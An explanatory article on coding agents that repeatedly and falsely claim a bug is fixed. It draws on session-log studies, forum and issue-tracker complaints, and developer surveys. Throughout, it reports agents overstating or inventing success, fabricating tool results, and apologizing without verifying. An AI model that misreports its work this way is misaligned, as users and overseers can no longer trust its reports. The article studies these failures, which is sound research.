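# Repeated false claims that a bug is fixed, in debugging with coding agents

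## How an exchange of repeated false fix claims runs

A coding agent, such as Claude Code, Codex or the agent in the Cursor code editor, is a language model that reads and edits files, runs commands and reports back to a user in conversation. When a user describes a bug, the agent looks for a cause in the code, makes a change and says the bug is fixed. Sometimes the bug is still there. The user objects, and the agent apologizes, makes another change and again says the bug is fixed when it isn't.

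A *fix claim* is the agent's statement that a reported bug no longer occurs. A *false fix claim* is one made while the bug still occurs, whether or not the agent had reason to know that, so the term does not imply lying. *The loop* means two or more rounds, all about the same bug, in which the agent makes a false fix claim, the user objects, and the agent apologizes and makes a new fix claim. Anthropic's guide for users of Claude Code, its coding agent, describes a broader version as a common failure pattern called "Correcting over and over", in which the agent gets something wrong, the user corrects it, the result is still wrong, and the user corrects it again.

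### What the agent observes and what only the user observes

A *session* is one conversation with an agent, and a *turn* is one user message together with the agent's work and reply. During a turn, the model writes out requests, for instance to open a file, search the code or run a command. The software around the model executes each request, known as a *tool call*, and returns the result, usually as text. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Of the 2 million tool calls in the collection, more than 45% were shell commands, which are typed instructions for operating a computer. Agents tended to start a turn by reading and searching, and to edit and run builds later.

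The agent's only information about the program's current state comes from these results and from what the user types or pastes in. Anthropic lists the checks that produce a result Claude Code can read: a test suite, a build's success or failure code, a linter (a program that scans source code for likely mistakes), a script that compares output with a stored correct version, and a browser screenshot. Users can also connect a database or a monitoring system.

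Many bugs appear outside the environment where the agent runs. A button does nothing in the user's browser, a report comes out wrong with real customers' records, or a program crashes on Windows while the agent is running on Linux. Unless someone has connected the agent to the place where the bug appears, only the user can see the bug or tell whether it is gone.

*Introducing Debug Mode* (Slepak, 2025) describes a setting in Cursor that divides debugging between the agent and the user. The agent begins with several guesses about the cause and inserts logging statements, lines of code that record what the program does as it runs. The user then triggers the bug, and the logs turn what happens on the user's screen into text that the agent can read. After the agent reads the logs and proposes a change, the user repeats the steps that triggered the bug and marks it as fixed if it is gone. Slepak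 leaves this decision to the user because a change may work technically and still not feel right, and the agent "can't make that call on its own".

Ordinary sessions have no such handover unless someone arranges it. In the Claude Code sessions that Baumann and colleagues examined, the agent stopped to ask a clarifying question in only about 3% of turns. Anthropic writes in its guide that "Claude stops when the work looks done," and that without a check Claude can run, looking done is the only signal available and the user has to notice every mistake.

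### One round, step by step

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) opens with a case from the SWE-chat logs that contains a whole round in a few messages. A user's server was failing with errors because two parts of it were querying database tables that did not exist. A database keeps its data in tables, which a program has to create with statements in the SQL language before anything can look up data in them.

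The agent found a plausible fix and added calls to the project's routine for setting up the tables. It then told the user that the change "ensures tables exist" before the two components query them. This fix claim is about the state of the database, but the agent had only edited the code that was supposed to produce that state.

The agent edited the code and claimed the bug was fixed without checking, inferring the result from the presence of the calls. Running the routine once and listing the database's tables would have shown whether the fix worked, and so would restarting the server and watching for the error.

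The user restarted the server, got the same errors and said so. A user message saying that the agent's work is broken or that the bug is still there is a *failure report*. Failure reports are one form of *pushback*, which is any user message that corrects or rejects the agent's work or reports that it failed. Baumann and colleagues use the same three categories to label pushback, with "undo that" as an example of a rejection and "same error, try again" as an example of a failure report. Their corrections include changes of mind ("actually, let's do X instead"), so not every pushback message points to a bug.

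The agent only now went back to the routine it had been calling, and found that the routine discarded all the SQL it received. The routine processed the SQL in chunks and dropped any chunk that began with a comment, a note for human readers that the database ignores. In this project, every chunk began with a comment. The rule was probably meant to skip stray comments, but it also discarded the table definitions below them. The agent had really made the calls, but they created nothing. This discovery led to the admission.

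In the case Yang and colleagues describe, the exchange did not become a loop, because the objection led the agent to re-examine its wrong assumption. If the agent had instead moved the calls earlier in the startup sequence or added more of them, the edit would have looked reasonable but left the tables missing. The agent could then have claimed again that the bug was fixed, and the exchange could have become a loop.

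These cases don't show that this is the usual outcome, because Yang and colleagues selected only those in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then conceded or corrected it. That excluded sessions in which the agent never found its mistake, some of which appear in the SWE-chat logs. In one, which an automated rater scored 10 out of 100 for success, the agent kept changing the wrong animation setting despite the user's corrections and never tested its assumption about which setting mattered.

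### Three things "fixed" can mean

"Fixed" can mean that the agent changed the code, that a check passed, or that the user's symptom is gone. The database agent had changed the code but announced that the symptom was gone. Yang and colleagues found at least one false or unsupported claim of any kind in 37% of the work reports they sampled, and several of their cases involve one of these states being reported as another.

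A code change may never reach the program the user is running. In one session, the agent repaired a project's release process and told the user that the repair was "already on that PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of changes that maintainers merge into the main version). The pull request had merged more than an hour before the repair, so the merged version lacked it. Another agent pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy", but the health result came from the old version, which was still running. The new build had not started.

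A check can pass without testing the situation in which the bug occurs. A user of OpenCode, itself a coding agent, had a plugin that made the program hang at startup. The agent working on the bug rebuilt the plugin and ran a test that started it in isolation, with a mock client (a dummy in place of the real program). The test passed, and the agent assured the user that OpenCode would start without hanging, but it hung when the user tried it. An agent can also read too much into a check's output. One agent filtered a linter's output down to a summary line showing that it had checked 236 files and applied no fixes, then reported "All clean". That summary can appear alongside errors, and a later run found one.

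For the person who reported a bug, the symptom is gone when doing what caused it before no longer does, and this is what a fix claim asserts. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, reproduce an exchange in which the user asked the agent to go through a task again, item by item, and confirm that the feature worked. The agent answered that 10 of 10 items were in place and that the whole chain functioned. In the next message, the user reported an error when adding an extra IP address, which occurred because the database lacked the column meant to hold it. Tang and colleagues describe the general pattern as an agent turning "a partial or unverified state into a completion claim".

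An *unsupported fix claim* goes beyond what the agent's own checks established, even if it turns out to be true. The database claim was both false and unsupported. If the routine had worked, the claim would have been true but still unsupported, because the agent had never looked at the tables. Yang and colleagues make the same distinction in their labelling. They did not take a gap in the support for a claim as showing that the claim was false, and they did not mark a report as unfaithful merely because the agent had run no test.

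*Reproduction* means making a bug occur on demand, so that its absence after a code change is evidence that the change fixed it. The *reproduction steps* are the actions, inputs and environment that make the bug occur. For the missing tables, the steps were to start the server and look for the error. According to Cursor's documentation, the agent in Debug Mode writes out the steps, and the user runs them again after the change.

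Without a way to reproduce the bug, a clean run is weak evidence of a fix. If a bug appears in one run out of five and the agent changes something irrelevant, the next run will still be clean 80% of the time. The chance of n clean runs in a row without a repair is 0.8ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at the fourteenth run. Users can make the same mistake, accepting a fix and then reporting the same bug days later.

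### Three exchanges that resemble the loop

Two bugs can alternate. For example, a menu closes too soon, so the agent lengthens a delay. The menu then stays open when it should close, so the agent shortens the delay, and the menu closes too soon again. A fault that a change introduces into something that worked before is called a *regression*, and Tang and colleagues list regressions among the ways agent-written code breaks projects. To the user, this feels just like the loop of repeated false claims, but each fix claim may have been true of the bug it addressed. Successive failure reports show the difference, because the symptom stays the same in the loop but alternates here. Better evidence about only one of the menu's faults would not help the agent, which needs a check that covers both at once.

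An agent can also get stuck by itself, running the same failing command or making the same edit repeatedly within a single turn. This involves no fix claim and no objection, since the user has not spoken. Neither a wish to please the user nor the user's temper can contribute to this repetition. Claude Code has a safeguard for a related situation, in which a user-installed script keeps the turn from ending until a check passes. According to Anthropic, Claude Code ends the turn anyway after the script blocks it eight times in a row.

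Sometimes the agent has fixed the bug, but the user is viewing a cached page or has not restarted the program, and so reports that nothing has changed. The report may be worded exactly as it would be if the bug were still there. An agent that accepts it without checking will start changing code that works.

An agent's claim that the user is seeing an old version is a guess about the user's environment, and it needs a check as much as any fix claim does. Tang and colleagues describe a developer who pasted in the errors from a failed build, which named particular source files. The agent replied that those files did not exist in the current project and blamed an outdated configuration at Netlify, the web-hosting service. The developer ran the build again and got the same errors from the same files.

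### What might keep it going

Three factors are commonly suspected of causing repeated false fix claims, and they could work together. One is *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to say or do what pleases the user where the evidence does not support it. At the end of a turn, sycophancy could lead the agent to report a fix because the user would welcome the news. After the user objects, it could lead the agent to accept the complaint, apologize and edit the code without first finding out what went wrong. Experimenters can test whether the agent is following the evidence or just agreeing by controlling whether the complaint is true.

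An agent that cannot reproduce the bug cannot tell whether a change fixed it, so it begins each new attempt knowing about as little as it did before the last one. The user's report is its only test result.

The user's frustration may also prolong the exchange. Messages may grow shorter and angrier with each round, and one like "same error, try again" gives the agent almost no new information. But annoyed users sometimes supply what the agent needs. Yang and colleagues describe a user who, after hearing that the agent had changed the code behind a display error, rebuilt the program, tried it on a newly saved session and reported that it was "broken still". They count the message as dissatisfied, but it ruled out an outdated build and gave the agent a specific case to test.

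## What users report in forums, issue trackers and surveys

Users of products from at least three companies (Cursor, Google and Anthropic) have publicly described coding agents repeatedly and falsely claiming to have fixed a bug. Most of these accounts are a few sentences long and don't include a session log. They show that this happens and what it looks like to users, but not how common it is, since few people post about a bug that an agent fixed on the first attempt.

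### Forum posts

In *Getting stuck in a loop*, a thread on Cursor's user forum that was online by May 2025, the original poster wrote that Cursor would fix a bug but introduce a new error, and that asking it to fix the new error brought the original bug back. This happened repeatedly, and the user wasn't sure whether the prompts were to blame. The account fits two alternating bugs better than repeated false claims about one, so searching forums for the word "loop" would be a poor way to count cases of such claims.

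Another Cursor user filed a bug report, *Claude Opus 4 loops endlessly & ignores code‑fix instructions*, about a version 1.2 release of the editor. The user had asked Anthropic's Opus 4 to correct only an off-by-one error. The model repeated the same text across responses, added unrelated commentary and never produced corrected code. Unusually for such posts, this one lists steps to reproduce the problem, but they begin with pasting in an unspecified "code snippet". The steps also include no claim by the model that it had fixed the bug, so this looks more like a model repeating itself than an agent misreporting its work.

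The report that most closely matches this pattern of repeated false claims is *Flash glitching fixed it thinks it fixed*, a thread on Google's AI developer forum that was online by early March 2026. In it, Techniq42 described Gemini's behaviour in several Google products. When the user asked for a correction, Gemini appeared to work on the problem, returned exactly the same output and announced that it was fixed. When told to check its work, it apologized profusely for missing the fault and then did the same thing again. At one point the user had it produce an output and then check it, after which Gemini "escalated the issue", but nobody replied. The user seems to have believed the escalation was real, but Gemini may not have escalated anything.

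Google's staff responded by asking for the specific prompt or procedure so they could replicate the results. Like an agent that receives the message "still broken", they had a description of the symptom but no way to reproduce it.

In *Debugging Decay*, Vaughan jokes about a typical session in which the twenty-fifth prompt reads: "JUST FIX THE STUPID BUTTON. AND STOP TELLING ME YOU ALREADY FIXED IT!" The prompt is invented, and Vaughan is developing tools for people who build software with coding agents. Still, it shows that at least one experienced user considers the repeated claim a separate complaint from the bug.

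### Issues filed against Claude Code

Anthropic keeps a public list of Claude Code bug reports, called issues, on GitHub. SynapseAI's *Claude prioritizes apologetic acknowledgment over actually fixing the reported error* reproduces part of issue 32656. According to the reporter, Claude acknowledges a correction, then either claims, without running any tool, that it has fixed the error or runs exactly the same broken code again. The reporter traces the first behavior to issue 32281 and places the overall pattern in the recovery phase of a longer chain of failures described in issue 32650. All three issues date from before June 2026, because GitHub numbers issues in order and issue 63538 was already open by then.

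A session log would show whether a tool ran between the apology and the claim, so that part of the complaint is easy to check. The reporter's explanation is that Claude put acknowledging the correction ahead of verifying the repair. That is harder to establish, because an agent that didn't know how to test its change could produce the same messages. SynapseAI files the issue under agents that retry without an exit condition, which doesn't fit well because a person intervenes in every round.

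Another complaint is about Claude's wording. In issue 3382, *Claude says "You're absolutely right!" about everything*, a user of Claude Code version 1.0.51 reported writing only "Yes please." and getting the answer "You're absolutely right!", although the user had made no claim. If Claude uses the phrase whatever the user writes, its appearance after a failure report is no sign that the agent has examined the failure. A model could still open with the phrase and then investigate properly, so the complaint doesn't show that a bad edit follows.

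Some users complain of the reverse, that the agent disputes the bug. AlgoCademy's *Your AI coding agent is gaslighting you* recounts how Claude Code failed to find the cause of a problem, then insisted that what the user had noticed wasn't really a problem. The article calls this sycophancy towards the agent's own earlier attempts. That stretches the word, but the case complicates any explanation based on agreeableness, since an agent that simply gave way to users would not argue with them about the bug.

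*Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results* (yurukusa, 2026) collects reports of the model describing output from commands that never ran or that stopped partway. According to issue 63538, this happens when Claude requests several tools at once and some of the requests are cancelled or seem to return nothing. In a debugging session, Claude could then support a claimed fix with an invented test result, which the user would have little reason to doubt.

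### How much belongs to the tool and how much to the model

A user who sees the same wrong answer twice usually can't tell whether the model or the software around it is responsible. In *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools*, Zhang, Uddin and colleagues (2026) classified 3,864 bug reports that the developers of three tools had closed by 12 December 2025: 2,343 for Claude Code, 1,192 for Codex and 329 for Gemini CLI. They read each report and its discussion, removed duplicates and reports caused by user error, and labelled the rest by cause and symptom.

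Most of the bugs had ordinary software engineering causes. Faulty connections to other services caused 21.4% of them and configuration problems 15.9%, while the model's reasoning or behaviour caused 10.0%. The model was the cause in about 7% of the reports for Claude Code, 13% of those for Gemini CLI and 15% of those for Codex.

Two of the symptom categories come close to false fix claims. In 45 reports (1.2%), the system claimed to have carried out actions that it had not. Another 17 (0.4%) involved inappropriate agreement or unintended behaviour. Neither category is specific to debugging, and a false claim to have saved a file would also count. Zhang and colleagues classed another 151 reports (3.9%) as status messages that did not match what had happened. They treat this as a usability problem, so a false "done" on the screen does not always come from the model.

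The figures, including the 1.2%, describe confirmed defects in a tracker, not how often agents make false claims, and they probably understate the model's part in the problems users experience. Zhang and colleagues generally counted a model's wrong output as a bug only if the tool produced it consistently, reasoning that one-off errors reflect the instability of the model's predictions. They also note that users rarely report such errors. A false fix claim in the middle of a long session is usually a one-off in this sense, because nobody can easily rerun the same conversation. Removing duplicates also means that a complaint filed a hundred times counts once.

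Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a fault in the tool that looked to users like a fault in the model. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation so that the model can later see why it made each edit. On 26 March 2026 Anthropic released a change meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user resumed a session after more than an hour's break. A bug caused it to clear reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working with less and less record of its reasons, and users complained that it was forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

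Someone who left to try out a fix and returned later to say that it had failed would probably have been affected, although Anthropic does not discuss claims that a bug is fixed. The company says its staff at first found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback, and neither their own use of the product nor their tests reproduced the problem. They took more than a week to confirm the cause. Anthropic credits users who sent in feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples with making the diagnosis possible.

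Hardly any complaint comes with as much evidence as that of Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chip maker AMD. TechRadar's *'Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks'* reports that she based it on an analysis of over 6,800 coding sessions and nearly 235,000 tool calls. She claimed that Claude Code had become less effective since around February 2026, a broader complaint than false claims of a fix. The earliest change that Anthropic identified, a cut in the default amount of reasoning, dates from 4 March, so the company's account may not cover everything she saw.

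Claude Code can also carry a false result from one part of a conversation to another. When a session grows too long for the model to process, the software condenses it into a summary, a step known as compaction. *Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (2026) documents a case in which a script was killed before finishing, but the summary recorded its results as confirmed and the next session relied on them. If that script had been testing a fix, the agent could have claimed without evidence that the bug was fixed, and the summary would have seemed to support the claim.

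### Fifteen applications built with five agents

Researchers at Columbia University's DAPLab built more than 15 applications themselves by vibe coding, which means describing the desired software to an agent without reading the code it writes. Their testing, as of November 2025, covered five products (Claude, Cline, Cursor, v0 and Replit). They recorded every failure, from small display faults to crashes, and identified nine patterns among several hundred failures, including mishandled business rules, insecure code and losing track of a growing codebase.

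False fix claims are not among the nine patterns. Their absence is only weak evidence that they are rare, because the patterns classify what was wrong with the applications, not what the agents said about them. The published table shows which patterns appeared in which product, but not how often.

Two of the patterns help explain how a false fix claim could arise. The agents could not see the interface, so they often misunderstood requests about layout. When asked for a calendar grid, one agent got the dates right but displayed them in a single vertical line. An agent that checked only the code could easily have reported success.

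Coding agents also tend to write code that hides errors. In a journal application, a user clicked a button to generate a summary of the day's entry. The request failed because the agent had used a placeholder instead of asking for a real access key, but the user saw a stock sentence beginning "Today was a good day". In a similar case, the screen stayed on "Generating…" while the actual error went to the browser's developer console, which people who don't program have little reason to open. DAPLab's researchers observe that this leaves both the user and the agent blind to the error. The user can report only that the summary is wrong, so the agent has no error text to work from.

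### Developer surveys

Surveys reach people who had no particular reason to post in a forum or issue tracker, but survey questions about faulty output mostly concern AI tools in general rather than coding agents.

More than 49,000 developers took part in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey (*Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI*, 2025), which asked what problems they had with AI tools and allowed more than one answer. The most common answer, at 66%, was "AI solutions that are almost right, but not quite". The second, at 45%, was that debugging AI-written code takes more time. These figures appear in ADMIN Magazine's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2025) and in ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026), which draws on the survey's AI section. Stack Overflow's own blog post gives 45% for almost-right answers and 66% for extra time spent fixing them, but it probably switched the two.

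An almost-right answer differs from a false claim that a bug is fixed. Code can be slightly wrong without anyone having claimed that it fixes a particular bug, and code falsely claimed to fix a bug can miss it entirely.

Stack Overflow released its 2026 survey on 6 October. Libnanews' *Developers* (2026) reports 30,903 valid responses from 169 countries, collected between 23 June and 5 August, but only 17,464 people answered the question about which AI tools they use. Almost half of respondents said they trust AI when they can easily verify its work, and 6.6% said they would trust it with important decisions. Libnanews gives no new figure for almost-right answers, so its article can't be used to compare them with 2025. Stack Overflow recruits mainly through its own website, blog and mailing list, according to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026).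 The respondents are volunteers, not a random sample.

JetBrains, which makes programming tools, surveyed 28,945 developers for its 2026 report. According to the Chinese news site IT之家 (*全球近 3 万开发者洞察*, 2026), 58% said they spend more time reviewing AI output, 42% spend more time correcting or rewriting it, and 38% have trouble getting the result they expect, though 76% of regular AI users also said that it speeds up their coding.

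Another survey, Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026), asked 1,149 developers how effective AI tools are at particular tasks. It found that 65% had used them for debugging and 44% rated them very or extremely effective at it. Debugging ranked ninth of eleven uses, far below writing documentation at 74%. Sonar sells software that checks code, so it has an interest in the finding that AI code needs checking. According to the Japanese outlet @IT, in *AIコーディングが日常化、だが「コードを信頼できない」「検証もやり切れない」* (2026), 61% of the developers in the same survey said that AI often produces code that looks correct but isn't reliable, yet only 48% always check its output before committing it. Developers who skip the check may not learn for some time that a fix claim was false, so public complaints miss some false claims, just as they leave out successful repairs.

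## How often agents misreport fixes in recorded sessions

Unlike forum posts, logs of real sessions also include the repairs that worked, so researchers can calculate rates from them. Four groups have used such logs to count something close to false fix claims, and their main figures are 45.7%, 22.58%, 37.24% and 1.8%. These figures are compatible because each group counted a different thing and divided it by a different total.

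### Where the logs come from

All four groups took at least some of their sessions from SWE-chat, so their results are not independent. Programmers usually keep a project in a *repository*, a folder with a history of saved changes called *commits*. Entire.io, an open-source tool, stores transcripts of agent sessions in the repository and links them to the commits they produced. To build SWE-chat, Baumann and colleagues search GitHub for public repositories that use the tool and download the transcripts if the project's licence allows redistribution. Their April 2026 release covered 205 repositories. The September release covers 707 repositories and 589 users, and 69% of its sessions come from Claude Code.

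Tang and colleagues combined 5,785 sessions from SWE-chat with 14,789 from SpecStory, a tool that saves agent conversations as text files in the project's folder. Most SpecStory sessions took place in a code editor such as Cursor, while developers in SWE-chat mostly ran the agent from the command line.

All four groups judged what happened from the transcripts. When they treated a bug as still present, they relied on the user's report or other evidence in the log.

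### How often users object

Baumann and colleagues used a small language model, Qwen3.5-9B, to label each user prompt as a correction, a rejection, a failure report or no pushback, based on the prompt and the conversation before it. In Claude Code sessions, users pushed back in 45.7% of turns and interrupted the agent in about another 4.5%, for a total of 50.2%. Users who left nearly all the code to the agent pushed back about as often as those who wrote some of it themselves.

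The 45.7% combines all three kinds of pushback, so the share of turns with a failure report is lower. A failure report may also concern a new feature that never worked, with no earlier claim of a fix. Debugging accounts for 12.1% of prompts across all the agents in the collection, which suggests that most pushback is about something other than a failed bug fix. The comparison is rough because the researchers had each prompt's purpose labelled without its context, so a message like "still broken" could have ended up among the 31.5% labelled "other".

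The model that labeled the prompts made many errors. Two annotators agreed on whether a prompt was pushback in 85 of 90 cases. The model matched their settled answer in 79 of 100 cases, and it chose the right one of the four labels in 67. Baumann and colleagues used it because a more accurate model would have cost much more to run. If all 21 errors were prompts wrongly labeled as pushback, the true pushback rate would be about 25%. If all were pushback that the model missed, the rate would be about 67%. If the model mislabeled the same share of pushback and non-pushback prompts, the true rate would be about 43%, close to the published one.

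The model may have raised false alarms, because the researchers told it to lean toward labeling doubtful prompts as pushback if they contained words such as "broken" or "doesn't work". People also use these words when they first report a bug, even one the agent didn't cause.

Pushback varies a lot by type of work. Baumann and colleagues grouped English prompts by meaning and found 20 topics, which covered 47.6% of the prompts. The pushback rate reached 74% for frontend work, meaning the parts of a program that users see and click. Agents may do worse where only the user can see the result, but pushback also includes users changing their minds about colours and spacing. The only other topic with a rate as high, debugging of version-control records, consists mostly of prompts from Entire.io's own repository.

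### Objections to the agent's account of its work

To find out what the objections were about, Tang and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 read each session as a whole and list its *episodes*. An episode is a single case where the agent departed from what the developer had asked for or meant, and the developer said so in the conversation. The model had to quote the relevant messages for each episode.

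The model flagged too many cases, including behaviour that no developer had complained about and failures it attributed to agents using information that wasn't in the log. A second pass with the same model discarded 13,778 of the 29,896 records, leaving 16,118. Two annotators then checked 200 of the remaining records and accepted 93% as genuine.

Tang and colleagues sorted the episodes into seven kinds, and an episode could belong to more than one:

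| Kind of breakdown | Share of 16,118 episodes |
|---|---|
| Breaking an explicit instruction or constraint | 38.33% |
| Misreading what the developer wanted | 26.95% |
| Inaccurate self-reporting | 22.58% |
| Faulty code | 17.82% |
| Wrong diagnosis of the project or the problem | 11.56% |
| Going beyond the request | 10.20% |
| Malformed commands | 2.87% |

Inaccurate self-reporting includes false fix claims that the user caught, such as when an agent said a display change worked and the developer then reported that it still failed. It also includes false claims about uploads, deployments and tests. In 27.56% of inaccurate self-reporting episodes, the agent had also broken an explicit constraint, typically by reporting that it had met a condition it hadn't.

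The 22.58% comes to about 3,640 episodes. Even if each occurred in a different session, fewer than 18% of the 20,574 sessions would contain one. The share is lower if some sessions had several.

Inaccurate self-reporting accounted for 26.66% of the episodes users complained about with command-line agents, compared with 20.36% for agents in editors. But command-line agents had fewer episodes of any kind, 0.051 per user turn against 0.132 in editors. Multiplying each share by its rate gives roughly 1.4 episodes of inaccurate self-reporting per 100 user turns on the command line and 2.7 in editors.

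Between February 2025 and April 2026, episodes fell by about 0.8 per 100 user turns each month, while the share involving inaccurate self-reporting rose. The higher share doesn't necessarily mean that agents misreported more often. For example, if episodes fell from 10 to 5 per 100 turns and the share rose from 20% to 25%, inaccurate reports would fall from 2 to 1.25 per 100 turns.

Part of both trends may also come from the growing use of command-line agents, which have fewer episodes per turn but a larger share of misreporting. When Tang and colleagues analysed the two settings separately, the share of inaccurate self-reporting still rose in each, but neither rise was statistically significant. They caution that the trends cannot be separated from changes in the models and in the balance between the two settings. The figures do suggest that misreporting has not declined as fast as faulty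 code, whose share fell.

A false fix claim usually combines faulty code with a claim that the code works, so faulty code and inaccurate self-reporting should tend to appear in the same sessions. Tang and colleagues found that they appeared together 1.20 times as often as expected if the two were unrelated, a ratio called *lift*. If each occurred in 10% of sessions, for example, a lift of 1.20 would mean that 1.2% of sessions contained both, rather than the 1% expected by chance.

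Faulty code and false reports appeared in the same session 1.20 times as often as chance would predict. Session length could explain part of this, because long sessions have more room for every kind of breakdown. It can't explain all of it, because faulty code and broken instructions appeared together less often than chance would predict (0.71 times). The 1.20 may be too low, since the annotation rules favoured the most central aspects of an episode, and a failed repair that the agent announced as a success might have received only one of the two labels. The measure also doesn't show that the faulty code and the false report in a session concerned the same bug.

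After a session with at least one episode, the next session in the same repository had one 51.9% of the time, compared with 33.6% otherwise. Tang and colleagues suggest that problems recur until someone deals with the cause. Another explanation is that adjacent sessions often share a developer, and some developers object more readily than others.

"Cannot determine" made up 48.17% of the causes assigned to inaccurate self-reporting, usually because the conversation did not include the relevant state of the project. Readers can therefore rarely tell from the transcripts whether an agent misreported a fix out of sycophancy or because it had no way to test the change.

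### Reports checked against the log

Objections reveal only the false claims that users noticed and complained about. Yang and colleagues avoided that limit by checking reports regardless of the user's response. They randomly selected 500 SWE-chat sessions and took one work report from each where they could. They then removed reports that were out of scope or unclear, which left 435. One researcher compared each report's claims with the log up to that point, and another verified the result.

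162 reports, or 37.24%, contained at least one false or unsupported claim. Of these, 62 had one such claim, 43 had two and 57 had three or more. With a sample of this size, chance could move the percentage by about 4.5 points in either direction.

Yang and colleagues later tested an automatic detector on 2,356 claims from 409 of the reports. The detector's published error rates imply that roughly 480 of the claims, or a fifth, were false or unsupported. The average report had nearly six claims. If these false or unsupported claims had been scattered at random, about 70% of reports would have contained at least one, so they must be concentrated in a minority of reports. A user who finds one unfounded claim in an agent's report has good reason to check the rest of it.

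The 37.24% includes errors that have nothing to do with bugs, so it is not a rate of false fix claims. A wrong number counts as much as a failed repair. In one case, an agent added four to-do notes to an existing six and reported a total of 14 instead of 10.

Yang and colleagues examined what the misreports were about using a second set of claims, which they built from 1,221 of the inaccurate self-reporting episodes that Tang and colleagues had labelled. Of the 339 claims that agents had conceded after a challenge and that Yang and colleagues could classify, 235 (69.3%) overstated what the work had achieved.

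This group has three subtypes. In the largest, with 110 claims (32.4%), the agent says the work is complete when part of it is missing. In one session, the task was to replace text boxes with a dropdown menu for choosing a domain. The agent changed one form, the build passed, and it reported "All changes are in place". Separate controls on the same page for adding and editing entries still used text boxes.

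In another 71 claims (20.9%), the agent promised behaviour that the code didn't deliver in at least one case the promise covered. One agent raised a service's default number of search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see all the serious findings. The page always asked specifically for 100 results, so the new default never applied and the user would have seen no difference. If the agent had tested the service without specifying a number, the change would have appeared to work.

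In the remaining subtype, with 56 claims (16.5%), the agent treated a real but intermediate step as proof of the final result. Examples are the missing database tables and the plugin that passed a test in isolation. This subtype is closest to what people usually mean by an unsupported fix claim, but users also reply "it's still broken" to the other two.

Some claims outside this group would also look like false fix claims to a user. In 13 cases (3.8%), the agent changed one thing but reported the work as done on another. One user wanted a card on the screen to show the reason for an error. The agent changed a similar list on the settings page and reported that the reason would now appear on the card.

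In another 25 claims (7.4%), the agent presented a guess about the cause as fact. For example, an agent working on silent audio playback named one component as the cause, although nothing in the log ruled out the others. Such a claim can prolong the exchange, because the next repair will probably target that component.

The 69.3% figure probably overstates the share of success claims in misreporting as a whole. The set contains only errors that users noticed and agents conceded, and users quickly notice a button that doesn't work but may never notice a wrong explanation or file count. Multiplying 69.3% by 37.24% would therefore not give a valid rate of false success claims.

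### Severe cases only

Baumann and colleagues cite a much lower figure, "overselling of task success in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions". The figure comes from *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, for which the research organisation Transluce examined 8,600 sessions from SWE-chat and from its own staff's use of coding agents. Transluce defines overselling as giving the user a materially better picture of the work than the evidence in the transcript supports, when the agent could easily have given an accurate one.

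Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 read each transcript and judged whether it contained overselling and, if so, whether the overselling was severe. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then argued against each severe verdict and could overturn it. The 1.8% counts only the severe cases, about 86 of 4,788 SWE-chat sessions. Baumann and colleagues' paper omits that qualification, so a reader could take 1.8% as the rate of all overselling.

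Transluce calls a case severe if it had serious consequences, such as untested code going live, or if it was flagrant. One case it rates as overselling but not severe is very close to an ordinary fix claim. A user reported that a new link was missing from a dashboard. The agent found that the code had never gone live, deployed it, and listed the link as present in the sidebar under "Verified working". It had never seen the sidebar, because its request for the page was redirected to the sign-in screen. Transluce doesn't consider the case severe because the user could check the claim at a glance and the agent had some basis for it.

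Most false fix claims would probably fall below the threshold for the same reasons. Transluce instructed the judge not to rate honest mistakes as severe, so an agent that misread a test result would not count. Transluce does treat an agent as flagrant if the agent repeats a false claim after the user has demanded accurate reporting, or after apologising for breaking that rule. None of the other three groups comes closer to counting repeated false fix claims, but this criterion covers only a small part of them, because a user who writes "still broken" five times hasn't necessarily asked for more accurate reports.

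Severe overselling occurred in about four (0.1%) of the 3,627 sessions from Transluce's own staff. The two sets differ in their users, projects and models, and Transluce warns against comparing models on this data because each handled a different, non-random selection of sessions. The rates differ more than tenfold under the same rules, so a rate from one group of developers may not hold for another.

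### One session, four counts

The main figures use four different units.

| Source | Unit | What counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baumann and colleagues | Turns in Claude Code sessions | The user corrects, rejects or reports a failure | 45.7% |
| Tang and colleagues | 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected | The agent misreported its own work | 22.58% |
| Yang and colleagues | 435 work reports, one per session | At least one false or unsupported claim, whether or not the user objected | 37.24% |
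| Transluce | 4,788 sessions | Severe overselling | 1.8% |

Suppose a session has ten user prompts. The user asks the agent to fix a button, the agent says it is fixed, and the user replies that it is still broken. The agent apologises and makes the same false claim, and the user objects again. The third attempt works, and the remaining seven prompts are about other things and go smoothly.

Baumann and colleagues would count pushback in two of ten turns, or 20%. Tang and colleagues would record one or two episodes and could label all of them inaccurate self-reporting, a rate of 100%. If Yang and colleagues drew one of the ten reports at random, they would have a 20% chance of picking one of the two false ones. Transluce would probably mark the session as overselling but not as severe, so it would not count toward the 1.8%.

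This session contains the loop, but none of the four methods would detect it because no group linked successive objections to the same bug. Two failure reports in a session could be about one bug that the agent failed to fix twice or about two unrelated bugs. So the four figures don't show how often the loop occurs, and none of them is a rate for false fix claims alone.

The order of the three misreporting rates makes sense once they refer to roughly the same unit. Severe overselling occurs in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions. Misreporting that a user noticed and objected to occurs in at most 18% of sessions in the larger collection. False or unsupported claims of any kind, noticed or not, appear in 37% of sampled reports. The gap between the last two rates suggests that many false claims go unchallenged, though part of the gap comes from minor errors that users had no reason to mention.

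### What the logs leave out

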